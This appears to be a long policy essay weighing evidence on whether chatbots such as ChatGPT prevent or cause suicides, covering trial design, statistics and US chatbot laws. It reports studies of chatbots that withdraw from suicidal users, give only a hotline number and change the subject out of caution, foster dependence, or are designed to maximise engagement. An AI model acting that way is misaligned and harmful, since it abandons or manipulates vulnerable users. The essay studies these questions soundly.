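Two people could agree that ChatGPT prevents two deaths per 100,000 and still disagree about whether it passes the net-benefit standard, because one thinks it causes one death per 100,000 and the other thinks it causes three. The audits, surveys and trials of chatbots so far are far too imprecise to settle which is right. A better count of at-risk users would not help either, because it would change the size of the net effect but not whether it is a benefit or a harm. With 1.2 billion users and the same 0.15% at risk, for example, there would be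 1.8 million at-risk users, and every total in the table would rise by a third.

The base rate limits how many deaths a chatbot can prevent. Suppose the same 1.35 million people came back every week for a year, and 200 per 100,000 of them would die without ChatGPT. ChatGPT would have to prevent more than half of those 2,700 deaths to reach the 1,400 in the table, which is hard to believe. At Litman's rate, about 23,600 people would die without ChatGPT, and preventing 1,400 of those deaths would take a much more plausible 6% reduction. If different people appeared each week, there would be more deaths to prevent.

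A chatbot can't prevent more deaths than would have occurred without it, but it could cause many more, because nearly everyone in the group would otherwise have lived. So the lower the users' risk, the fewer deaths a chatbot can prevent, while the number it could cause stays about the same. A companion app whose users are mostly healthy has to be very safe to pass a net-benefit test based on suicide alone.

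The ledger also leaves out the other 899 million or so weekly users, who show no explicit signs. If ChatGPT caused or prevented just 1.5 deaths per 100 million of them each week, for example by slowly changing how often lonely people see their friends, the total would match one death per 100,000 at-risk users. That would be about 700 deaths a year, less than 1% of the 79,000 suicides expected among users. An effect that small would be almost impossible to find, and national statistics would not reveal it.

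### Compared with what?

The shares *s* and *k* depend on the comparator we choose. Suppose that 190 of 100,000 at-risk users die in a year with today's chatbot. This number and those below are invented.

| What the same users would have instead | Deaths in a year | Effect of today's chatbot by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot and nothing in its place | 200 | 10 fewer deaths |
| The help they would otherwise have found | 185 | 5 more deaths |
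| A safer chatbot | 175 | 15 more deaths |

All three comparisons can be correct at once, even though they can put the same person in different categories. Someone who would die either with nothing or with today's chatbot, but live with the safer one, counts as doomed in the first comparison and killed in the last.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing between two versions of its model should compare them with each other, while a government considering a ban should compare current chatbot use with what people would do after the ban. Some would phone a hotline or tell a friend, some would tell nobody, and others would switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. An average over users as different as Sophie Rottenberg and Scout Stephen can hide benefit to one group and harm to another.

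A chatbot that ended every conversation as soon as suicide came up would score well when checked against a list of forbidden outputs. But Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be a harm. If they are right, a trial that compares a new model only with one that ends such conversations could make the new model look better than it is.

Observational studies have the same problem. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users who had companion chatbots with several control groups. The chatbot users' interactivity on Reddit was 18% lower than in one control group and 9% higher than in another, although the second difference was not significant when the researchers compared changes over time. A comparison of suicidal language could also change direction depending on the control group, though interactivity itself is not a measure of mental health.

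### How rare events limit what a study can show

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. This is the highest rate still compatible with the result, because with a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of the therapy chatbot Woebot tested a generative version on up to 42 simulated users before a trial and found no replies that broke their rules. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 7%. The trial recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, none of which caused serious harm.

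The same arithmetic shows how much testing a zero-tolerance rule for outputs requires. If a chatbot completes 1,000 test conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If 1.35 million at-risk users each had one such conversation a week, that rate would mean about 4,000 bad replies a week. To show that fewer than one conversation in a million goes wrong, a company would need three million test conversations without a failure. Software can simulate that many, but the results apply to real users only if the simulated users resemble them.

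For deaths, a study must compare two groups, because some at-risk users will die whatever the chatbot does. A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the proportion of people who die without a safeguard, and *p*₂ is the proportion who die with one. The constant 7.85 gives the study 80% power at the 5% significance level, so if the safeguard works as supposed, four in five such studies will detect its effect. The table shows how many people a one-year study would need to detect a 20% reduction in deaths.

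| Outcome and group | Expected per 100,000 a year without the safeguard | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, average Americans | 14 | 2.5 million |
| Suicide, at-risk users (assumed rate) | 200 | 176,000 |
| Suicide, people at high risk (Litman's rate) | 1,750 | 20,000 |
| Suicide attempt, at-risk users (assumed rate) | 4,000 | 8,500 |

The study needs fewer people when deaths are more common, but in each of the suicide rows it needs about 350 deaths in the group without the safeguard and 280 in the group with it. Detecting a smaller effect would require far more people, about three million in each group for a 5% reduction among at-risk users.

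Few university researchers could recruit 352,000 suicidal people, but OpenAI's software flags about four times that many in a single week. OpenAI therefore has enough users for the study, but it would lack a reliable way to find out which of them had died.

### Randomised safeguards and staggered releases

Software companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users, and they could test safeguards this way. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be notified if the user might need support. It could have offered the feature to a random half of users first and compared the two halves. Comparing people who named a contact with people who declined would be misleading, because those with someone to name are probably less isolated.

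But if only one in ten people accepted the offer, a 20% fall in deaths among them would be a 2% fall in the whole group, and the study would need more than 100 times as many people. Randomising only those who had asked for the feature would avoid this dilution, but it would make suicidal people wait for help they had requested, which is much harder to justify.

A less troubling experiment would compare two replies that clinicians consider equally defensible, such as giving a hotline number immediately or asking what has happened first. The company could randomise users when its software flags them, so that the study includes only the users it is meant to help. The trial would still need an independent board with the power to stop it, and a decision about how to handle consent. Asking for consent during a crisis could itself be harmful, so users would probably have to agree in advance, and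 those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

Five of the 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, including the Therabot trial, excluded people because of suicidal thoughts. This protects participants, but suicidal people then use similar products without any of the supervision a trial provides.

Staggered releases are easier to defend because every user eventually gets the safeguard. If the company chooses the order at random, rather than starting with the countries where it expects the fewest problems, the early and late groups are comparable until the late group gets the safeguard. The delay must also be long enough for the study to record enough deaths. With half of the 1.35 million at-risk users waiting and a death rate of 200 per 100,000 a year, about 26 people in the waiting group would die each week, so it would take about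 three months to reach 350. The company would need to stop the study early if the safeguard was clearly working, and it could not change the model in other ways during the study without making the result hard to interpret.

Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, call for independent, adequately powered trials of widely used chatbots. They object that Slingshot AI released its therapy chatbot, Ash, in August 2025 after a test with 50,000 users but no randomised trial. If Slingshot had made a randomly chosen half of those users wait for access, the test could have detected a 20% fall in suicide attempts, provided at least about 1.5% of those waiting attempted suicide during the test.

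### Outages and retired models

When ChatGPT fails for a few hours, its users lose access for reasons unrelated to their mental health, so an outage resembles a randomized experiment in which no researcher has to withhold access. But only about nine of its weekly users would be expected to die in any hour, and most of them would not have opened ChatGPT in that hour anyway. About 45 would be expected to die during a five-hour outage, and chance alone could change that number by 13 in either direction.

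Hotline calls are a better outcome to measure during a ChatGPT outage. The 988 Lifeline receives about 740 contacts an hour on average, so a 10% rise might be noticeable after allowing for the time of day. Such a rise would suggest that some people use ChatGPT and the hotline as substitutes, which matters for choosing what to compare ChatGPT with. It would not show whether either prevents deaths, and it would be smaller if some users switched to another chatbot.

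Users also permanently lose a particular chatbot when a company retires its model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, and also withdrew developers' access in February 2026. Because only paying users got the model back, researchers could compare how paying and non-paying users changed over the same months. People who pay for ChatGPT may be more attached to it, but comparing changes rather than levels would make that difference matter less.

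OpenAI reported that clinicians judged an updated GPT-5 to give 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. But replacing GPT-4o also took away what some users regarded as a companion. Even if the number of suicides had stayed constant, safer replies might have saved some people while the loss of the old model harmed others.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, have begun to study such events as a group. They found 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including the switch from GPT-4o and Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. They scored daily posts in Reddit forums about these products for signs of distress, and used other data series to predict what would have happened without the disruption. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression rose immediately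 when a disruption began. Suicidal expression rose more when the change removed features that sustained users' relationships with the chatbot.

This is good evidence that sudden withdrawal upsets some users, but it probably exaggerates how much disruptions upset people in general. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction to it. Upset users may also post more, so the tone of a forum can change without any one person becoming more suicidal. The study measures posts rather than deaths, and an immediate rise doesn't show whether the same people were better or worse off six months later.

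Above all, retiring a chatbot shows the effect of taking it away from people who rely on it. That is relevant to a regulator considering a ban, but it is a poor guide to whether those people should have had the chatbot in the first place. Researchers could not ethically withdraw a chatbot abruptly from suicidal users, but they can test gentler ways of withdrawing it. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

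### Death records and nonfatal outcomes

To count deaths, someone would have to match a company's accounts with official death records. The company could send a trusted agency each user's name, date of birth and chatbot version, but no conversations. The agency would look for matches and return only the number of deaths for each version, so the company would not learn who had died.

Many chatbot accounts could not be matched to death records, because people use false names or share accounts. This would be tolerable in a randomised study. If a third of deaths went unmatched in both groups, the study would need about 1.5 times as many people, but the comparison would remain fair. Without randomisation, linkage has a more serious bias. Heavy users might die more often because they were more ill to begin with, as with patients on antidepressants, and researchers could not use the records to separate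 the effect of the illness from that of the chatbot.

Linkage does not need users' conversations, but even a list of names marked as suicidal is dangerous information. Altman told Carlson that he wants a legal "AI privilege" to keep governments from obtaining what people tell a chatbot, like the protection for what people tell a doctor or lawyer. Users who feared exposure might stop confiding in ChatGPT, so the study could change the behaviour it was meant to measure. It would need strict limits on who held the list and for how long.

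A trial that measures nonfatal outcomes needs far fewer people. WHO says more than 20 adults may attempt suicide for each one who dies. If at-risk users attempted suicide 20 times as often as they died, a trial could detect a 20% reduction in attempts with about 8,500 people in each group instead of the 176,000 in the last row of the table above.

However, attempts are not a reliable substitute for deaths. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that women attempt suicide at higher rates than men but die by it at lower rates. A safeguard that worked mainly for women might therefore reduce attempts considerably and deaths only slightly. The chatbot's advice can also affect how many attempts are recorded. If a new version persuaded more people to go to hospital after an attempt, hospital records would show more attempts even if fewer took place. Asking all participants directly at fixed times would reduce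 this problem but miss people who stopped answering.

### A register of adverse events

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Bockting and colleagues propose a similar public register for chatbots, open to health professionals, users and their families. Its main use would be discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. It could not measure how common those harms were, because it would miss many people who were harmed and have no record of those who were not.

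A recent survey suggests what such a register would collect. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) received 237 responses from people reporting mental health harms linked to chatbots and kept 185 after removing duplicates and unusable answers. Ninety of these were second-hand, mostly from relatives and partners. A new mental illness was suspected in 44.9% of cases, and 32.4% involved a previous one. These reports are good reason to investigate, but a relative who notices psychosis and chatbot use in the same month can easily mistake which came first.

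ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of the reports, which is roughly in line with its popularity. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to about 60% during 2024 and 2025. A register that published report counts without the number of users would make the most popular product look the most dangerous.

Publicity would distort the numbers too, since a well-known lawsuit could prompt people to report events from years earlier. The FDA's review of the GLP-1 weight-loss drugs is a sensible model, because the agency investigated in response to reports but did not treat the reports as conclusive.

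A register also needs to define an adverse event. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies had done so, and only two had formal procedures for monitoring adverse events. They report that an FDA advisory committee has recommended AI-specific definitions and safety monitoring after release. Deaths and attempts are fairly easy to define, but harmful replies are harder, because the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

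Software could find some of these replies without waiting for a complaint. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a monitor called ASTRA on 100 conversations that clinicians had written. It recognised every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, and 74% of those in which the chatbot responded badly to those signs. It raised no false alarms about the chatbot's handling of self-harm, but with so few conversations the true false-alarm rate could be close to 5%. Checking one conversation a week from each of 1.35 million at-risk users could therefore produce up to about 67,000 false alarms a week, so people would have to check a sample before anyone published the totals. Letting outsiders scan private conversations would also need strong legal protection for users.

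Complaints and software would record few cases in which a chatbot prevented a death. A register could invite reports of such cases, but nobody could verify them, and companies would have a strong incentive to encourage their happiest users to submit them. It is better to use the register to detect harms and trials to estimate the net effect.

### What companies know and do not share

A chatbot company knows which version each user had, what the user wrote, how the chatbot replied and whether the user came back the next day, but families, doctors and coroners are more likely to know who died. OpenAI's announcements of October 2025 and February 2026 describe new safeguards but give no figures on what happened to users who encountered them. Even without death records, a company could report how many users followed a crisis referral and whether a new version changed that number.

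Saltz and Leibowicz write that AI companies develop safeguards largely in isolation, and that legal and competitive worries limit what they share. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people at OpenAI's offices in New York, including AI company staff, clinicians and people who had been suicidal or had harmed themselves. Its aims include a way to share information on users' behaviour and the effect of safeguards while protecting privacy. Participants could use what they heard but needed permission to say who had said it. That rule may have made companies more candid with each other, but it doesn't give outside researchers data they can check.

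A company that finds its chatbot caused 50 deaths and prevented 200 has produced evidence that 50 families could use to sue it, while most of the people saved do not know the chatbot saved them. Its lawyers might reasonably advise against doing the study. Bockting and colleagues suggest that companies pay into an independent research fund, arguing that outside studies would increase public trust. The fund would work only if companies also had to supply the data, because researchers without access to users' records could do little more than run further tests on simulated users.

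## Referral rules and bans

American states have begun to regulate chatbots without waiting for studies that could show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause. Some rules require chatbots to refer suicidal users to human help, while others ban certain uses or bar certain users. Referral rules still allow conversations that might help the user, a benefit that bans give up to prevent harm.

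### California's SB 243

California's rule is the mildest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It bars a company from offering a companion chatbot in the state unless the company maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. At a minimum, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

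If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The law exempts customer service and business tools, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health or self-harm, and voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

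The law treats a chatbot as a companion chatbot if it gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, however the company markets it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain uncertain about which ones. Whether the law covers these chatbots matters because one of them, Grok, was among the worst performers in the MIRROR-Eval tests.

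SB 243 strictly requires companies to have a protocol but is much less strict about results. A harmful reply could cost a company damages, but neither the reply nor a user's death would automatically take the chatbot off the market. The law also has no test of whether the chatbot does more good than harm. It comes closest to Britain's ALARP test, which would also require referrals because they cost a company almost nothing.

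A referral can still fail if the hotline number is wrong. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study published in August 2025 that evaluated 29 chatbots, most of them intended for mental health care. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for services in another country. The researchers rated none of the 29 as adequate.

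From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if the chatbot gained users, if more of them were suicidal, or if the company made its detection software more sensitive. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users contacted the service they were referred to, which would be better evidence of whether referrals work.

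### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois adopted a stricter rule in August 2025, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy here means services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

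Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar tasks, but they remain responsible for what it produces. They need the client's written consent before recording or transcribing a session for AI to process. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or write treatment plans without a professional's review. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

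The Illinois act applies zero tolerance to a whole category of product. It requires no finding of harm, whereas the Delaney Clause bans a food additive only after someone has found that it causes cancer. The act is also stricter than the strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever offers the product, because a company cannot get an exemption by proving that its chatbot is safe.

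The act would therefore prevent a company from selling Therabot in Illinois as a substitute for a therapist, although a randomised trial found that Therabot reduced symptoms. The act probably does not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not offer it as therapy, so residents can still confide in a product without such evidence. Read literally, the act would also stop a clinic from using software like Sona's, which alerts clinicians to signs of suicidal thinking.

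The ban is easier to defend where a chatbot poses as a therapist. Users may trust it more because of the title, but no licensed professional is responsible for its replies. Character.AI's "Therapist" character often gave harmful replies in MIRROR-Eval. Users would lose little if untested products could not be labelled as therapists. Banning a tested product that clinicians supervise is harder to justify.

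New Mexico has also restricted AI in mental health care, according to Scienceline. Nobody appears to have measured whether people in either state found a human therapist, switched to a general-purpose chatbot or went without help.

### Therapy chatbots as medical devices

Federal law, unlike Illinois law, lets a company bring evidence to the FDA and ask it to authorise a therapy chatbot. A product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent largely from what the maker says about the product. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a device, but the FDA usually does not oversee one sold to help people relax or cope with everyday stress.

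In November 2025, the FDA convened outside advisers to discuss devices that use generative AI to treat mental illness. It had not authorised any such device at that time.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside this system because their makers do not claim the chatbots treat anything. OpenAI knows that more than a million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intentions, but that does not by itself make ChatGPT a treatment in law. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people now ask whether such chatbots should count as medical devices. At present, a company that runs a trial and advertises the result invites regulation, even if its chatbot reaches far fewer suicidal people than a general-purpose one that gets no review.

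The FDA applies a net-benefit standard to a stated use and group of patients, as it does with antidepressants. This would be difficult with ChatGPT because the same model also writes code and plans holidays, and each new version might need new evidence. The agency could more easily review a separate mental health mode, but users might keep confiding in the ordinary one.

### Character.AI and users under 18

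On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its AI characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced a new age-checking system. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force from 25 November.

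Character.AI chose this policy itself, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. The policy applied something close to zero tolerance to one feature for one age group, since even teenagers who had used the chats without trouble lost them. The company's poor results in MIRROR-Eval support the decision. But a teenager who loses an AI confidant may have nobody else to talk to, whereas a child moved to the back seat, away from an air bag, could still ride in the car.

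In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the cut-off could leave some children at risk of self-harm or suicide. She wanted the state to issue a public warning. A Character.AI spokesperson replied that the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, announced the change widely, reduced chat time gradually and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

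There is no public count of how many teenagers came to harm, found human support or moved to another chatbot. The closest evidence is Do and colleagues' study of Reddit forums, which covered this closure and found a rise in suicidal expression when such disruptions began. That gives some support to Halpern's warning, but the study did not follow individual teenagers.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but that the planned age checks raised questions. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would keep access to the adult version, without the protections meant for teenagers, while an adult misclassified as a minor would lose a companion.

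### Newer laws for children

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York then passed the most comprehensive laws, and a bill in Congress would go further.

| Measure | Main rules for under-18s | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, California | Risk assessments, independent audits, crisis protocol, time limits and parental controls | Public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 |
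| New York's chatbot law | Ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature | Up to $25,000 per violation, and possible shutdown of the chatbot | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act, US Congress | Ban on companion chatbots, with age checks for users of all ages | $100,000 per violation | Approved by a Senate committee by May 2026 |

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors but keeps the suicide protocol for all users. Companies must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. By default, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, as Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports. Parents can change these limits or block access for a child under 16.

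News outlets reported that companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm, but Eichen and Leong describe a weaker duty. When a threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar service. A company can comply without telling any parent. The second option protects children who would hide their thoughts if they expected a parent to find out, but in other cases it leaves a parent who could help unaware of the danger.

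The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the law, says the law is meant to ensure that no child will die because of a chatbot again. That is a zero-tolerance goal for outcomes, but the law mostly requires companies to find and reduce risks and lets them keep selling their products. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

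Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, which would have prohibited companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes his objection that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". He was probably right. Every product in MIRROR-Eval produced some red flags, so no company could safely promise that its chatbot was incapable of a harmful reply.

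New York's law comes closer to zero tolerance for outputs. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that chatbots may not flatter children, encourage secrecy or suggest that they have emotions or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several banned categories are broad or undefined. A company may struggle to distinguish forbidden flattery from telling a frightened teenager that asking for help took courage, so the safest legal choice might be a colder chatbot.

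Congress had done little to regulate AI by late October 2026, according to ABC News. Saltz and Leibowicz mention proposed rules in China on chatbots, self-harm and young people.

### What companies do when a user mentions suicide

Most of the large companies already refer suicidal users to a hotline, but they differ on whether the chatbot should keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public policies as of February 2026.

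| Company and product | Approach to suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Software detects possible risk and shows a crisis banner; the company also tests whether Claude agrees with hopeless thoughts |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Sends high-risk messages to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| Meta (Llama) | Offers filters that outside developers can use to block harmful replies |
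| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Acknowledges the user's distress, suggests calming exercises and directs the user to professional care |
| xAI (Grok) | Prohibits the promotion of self-harm; shows crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | No public policy on self-harm |

OpenAI's plan to let adults name a trusted contact could help people who would never call a hotline, if they have someone to name and do so before a crisis.

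Companies sometimes send conversations about an imminent threat to human reviewers. But Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that then connected a suicidal user directly to a person or called the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. This policy spares users the frightening police visits that some hotline callers experience, but it also leaves nobody to send help when a user has already begun an attempt.

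Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when they introduce a patient directly to the next person who will care for them. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. A hotline number in a chat window is much more like the electronic referral. The Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a 2026 review, describes handoffs as a continuing problem for companies, especially when the user would rather keep talking to the chatbot. It also warns that legal requirements in different places may conflict or lack evidence.

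### A chatbot that stopped inviting conversation

Caution can do harm if a chatbot becomes distant when a user reveals how much danger they are in. In July 2025, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested for this using OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model (*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 2025). They recruited 43 mental health clinicians and trainees to play five fictional clients. In each conversation, the client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time and in an order that differed between clients. The clinicians then assessed each of the model's 829 replies.

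The model's replies almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but only 14% invited the client to continue the discussion. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure came in the first message and 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%) if it came in the seventh.

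Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal and warn that it could make a user feel judged or abandoned. The word is a little strong, because the model did not end the conversation and became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the client disclosed more. Each new message added a risk factor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of greater risk from the effect of a longer conversation. A control group of clients who disclosed nothing alarming would have shown whether the model also issues fewer invitations as an ordinary conversation gets longer.

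Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking patients about suicide does not give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce any they already have. Yet SB 243 requires companies to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", so it is reasonable to worry that a cautious lawyer could read the law as a reason to avoid the subject. A chatbot that gave a hotline number and changed the subject would probably satisfy the referral rule without doing what clinicians recommend.

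### After a user refuses a referral

Many people do not want the help that a chatbot recommends, and a referral rule does not specify what the chatbot should do next. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). A simulated user expressed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user refused, up to 10 times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

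All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and they did so in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. Almost all of these replies named a specific service. A regulator who checked only for a referral would see hardly any difference between the chatbots, but they behaved very differently after the user's first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help at that point, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all 10 refusals. Eight chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

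The four Claude models stopped making referrals but still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during this phase. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which also kept recommending help. Gemini 3.7 Flash would rank first under a rule that counted referrals, although it rarely checked how the user was.

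The less persistent chatbots were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This may comfort someone who has nobody else, but it may also encourage the dependence that worries clinicians. Of the replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Many of the replies that urged help came from persistent chatbots, which repeated their advice, so the figure mainly describes them. Even so, a counsellor would want to know whether the caller feared the police, could not afford a therapist or had already had a bad experience with a hotline.

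Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version always stopped refusing sooner. For OpenAI's two models, the average number of refusals before stopping fell by about half. Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral, so this does not show that newer versions are less safe. A person who heard the same advice 10 times might finally take it or might close the app.

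Neither study measured an outcome for a suicidal person. One used clinicians posing as users and the other used a script, so they cannot show whether withdrawal leads to deaths or whether persistence leads people to contact a hotline. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that companies may add to their apps. The results suggest a useful randomised trial in which a chatbot either repeats a refused referral or asks why the user is reluctant, and researchers count how many users later contact someone.

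### Access and adult choice

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that strict rules could lead to deaths. *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* (Omary and Huddleston, 2026) objects to the GUARD Act because many people with mental health conditions never seek professional help, and a chatbot may be the most reliable support some teenagers have. It cites the 30 Replika users who said the chatbot had saved them from suicide. But those users were adult students, so their accounts provide little evidence about the under-18s the bill would affect.

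Omary and Huddleston also point out that the American suicide rate began rising around 2000 and levelled off after 2018, before chatbots became popular. They are right that chatbots did not cause the long rise. But a few hundred deaths a year caused or prevented by chatbots could easily go unnoticed in the national rate.

Omary and Huddleston's argument about penalties is stronger. Under the GUARD Act, a company could pay $100,000 for a violation but nothing for turning away a suicidal teenager. They expect companies to respond by removing anything related to suicide and offering only a hotline number. Doctors may have reacted similarly to the boxed warning on antidepressants. The argument is weaker against SB 243, which has much smaller damages and lets the chatbot continue the conversation after a referral.

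They would prefer to protect companies from some lawsuits if the companies invest in better detection of mental health problems. This could encourage safer products, but a company might earn the protection by buying detection software that doesn't help anyone. A government that offered this protection could require the company to share data on results in return.

FIRE, an American free speech organisation, defends adult choice on principle. Its argument in *The case for treating adults as adults* is mainly about lawsuits by adult users, but it also applies to safety rules. FIRE says that if companies must remove anything that could upset their most vulnerable users, they will treat every adult as if they were "on suicide watch". It also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots, and that judges have traditionally declined to make speakers pay for emotional harm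 to a willing audience.

FIRE is right to worry about a rule that restricts everyone to protect a small group. Only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a ban on discussing death would mostly affect people in no danger, including novelists, nurses and the bereaved. A referral restricts them much less, because an adult who doesn't want a hotline number can ignore it and continue the conversation.

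The argument that adults should judge for themselves is weaker for someone in a psychotic episode or a suicidal crisis. Many people in a suicidal crisis later want to live, and hotlines already override some callers' wishes for that reason. But this is a better reason to direct help to the person in crisis than to restrict every adult.

### Children and products that prolong use

Adult choice and consent are weak defences for products that children use. Supporters of strict rules argue that children are less able to recognise bad advice, and that companies profit from keeping them in the conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, as saying that many companies design chatbots to "optimize user engagement". The group cites a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which heavy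 ChatGPT users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not prove that the chatbot made them lonely.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that in November 2025 Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation, rated the risk of using chatbots for teenagers' mental health as "unacceptable", after testing ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. The chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide fairly well but missed warning signs that appeared gradually. The organisation also feared that teenagers who found a chatbot good at homework would trust it too much on mental health.

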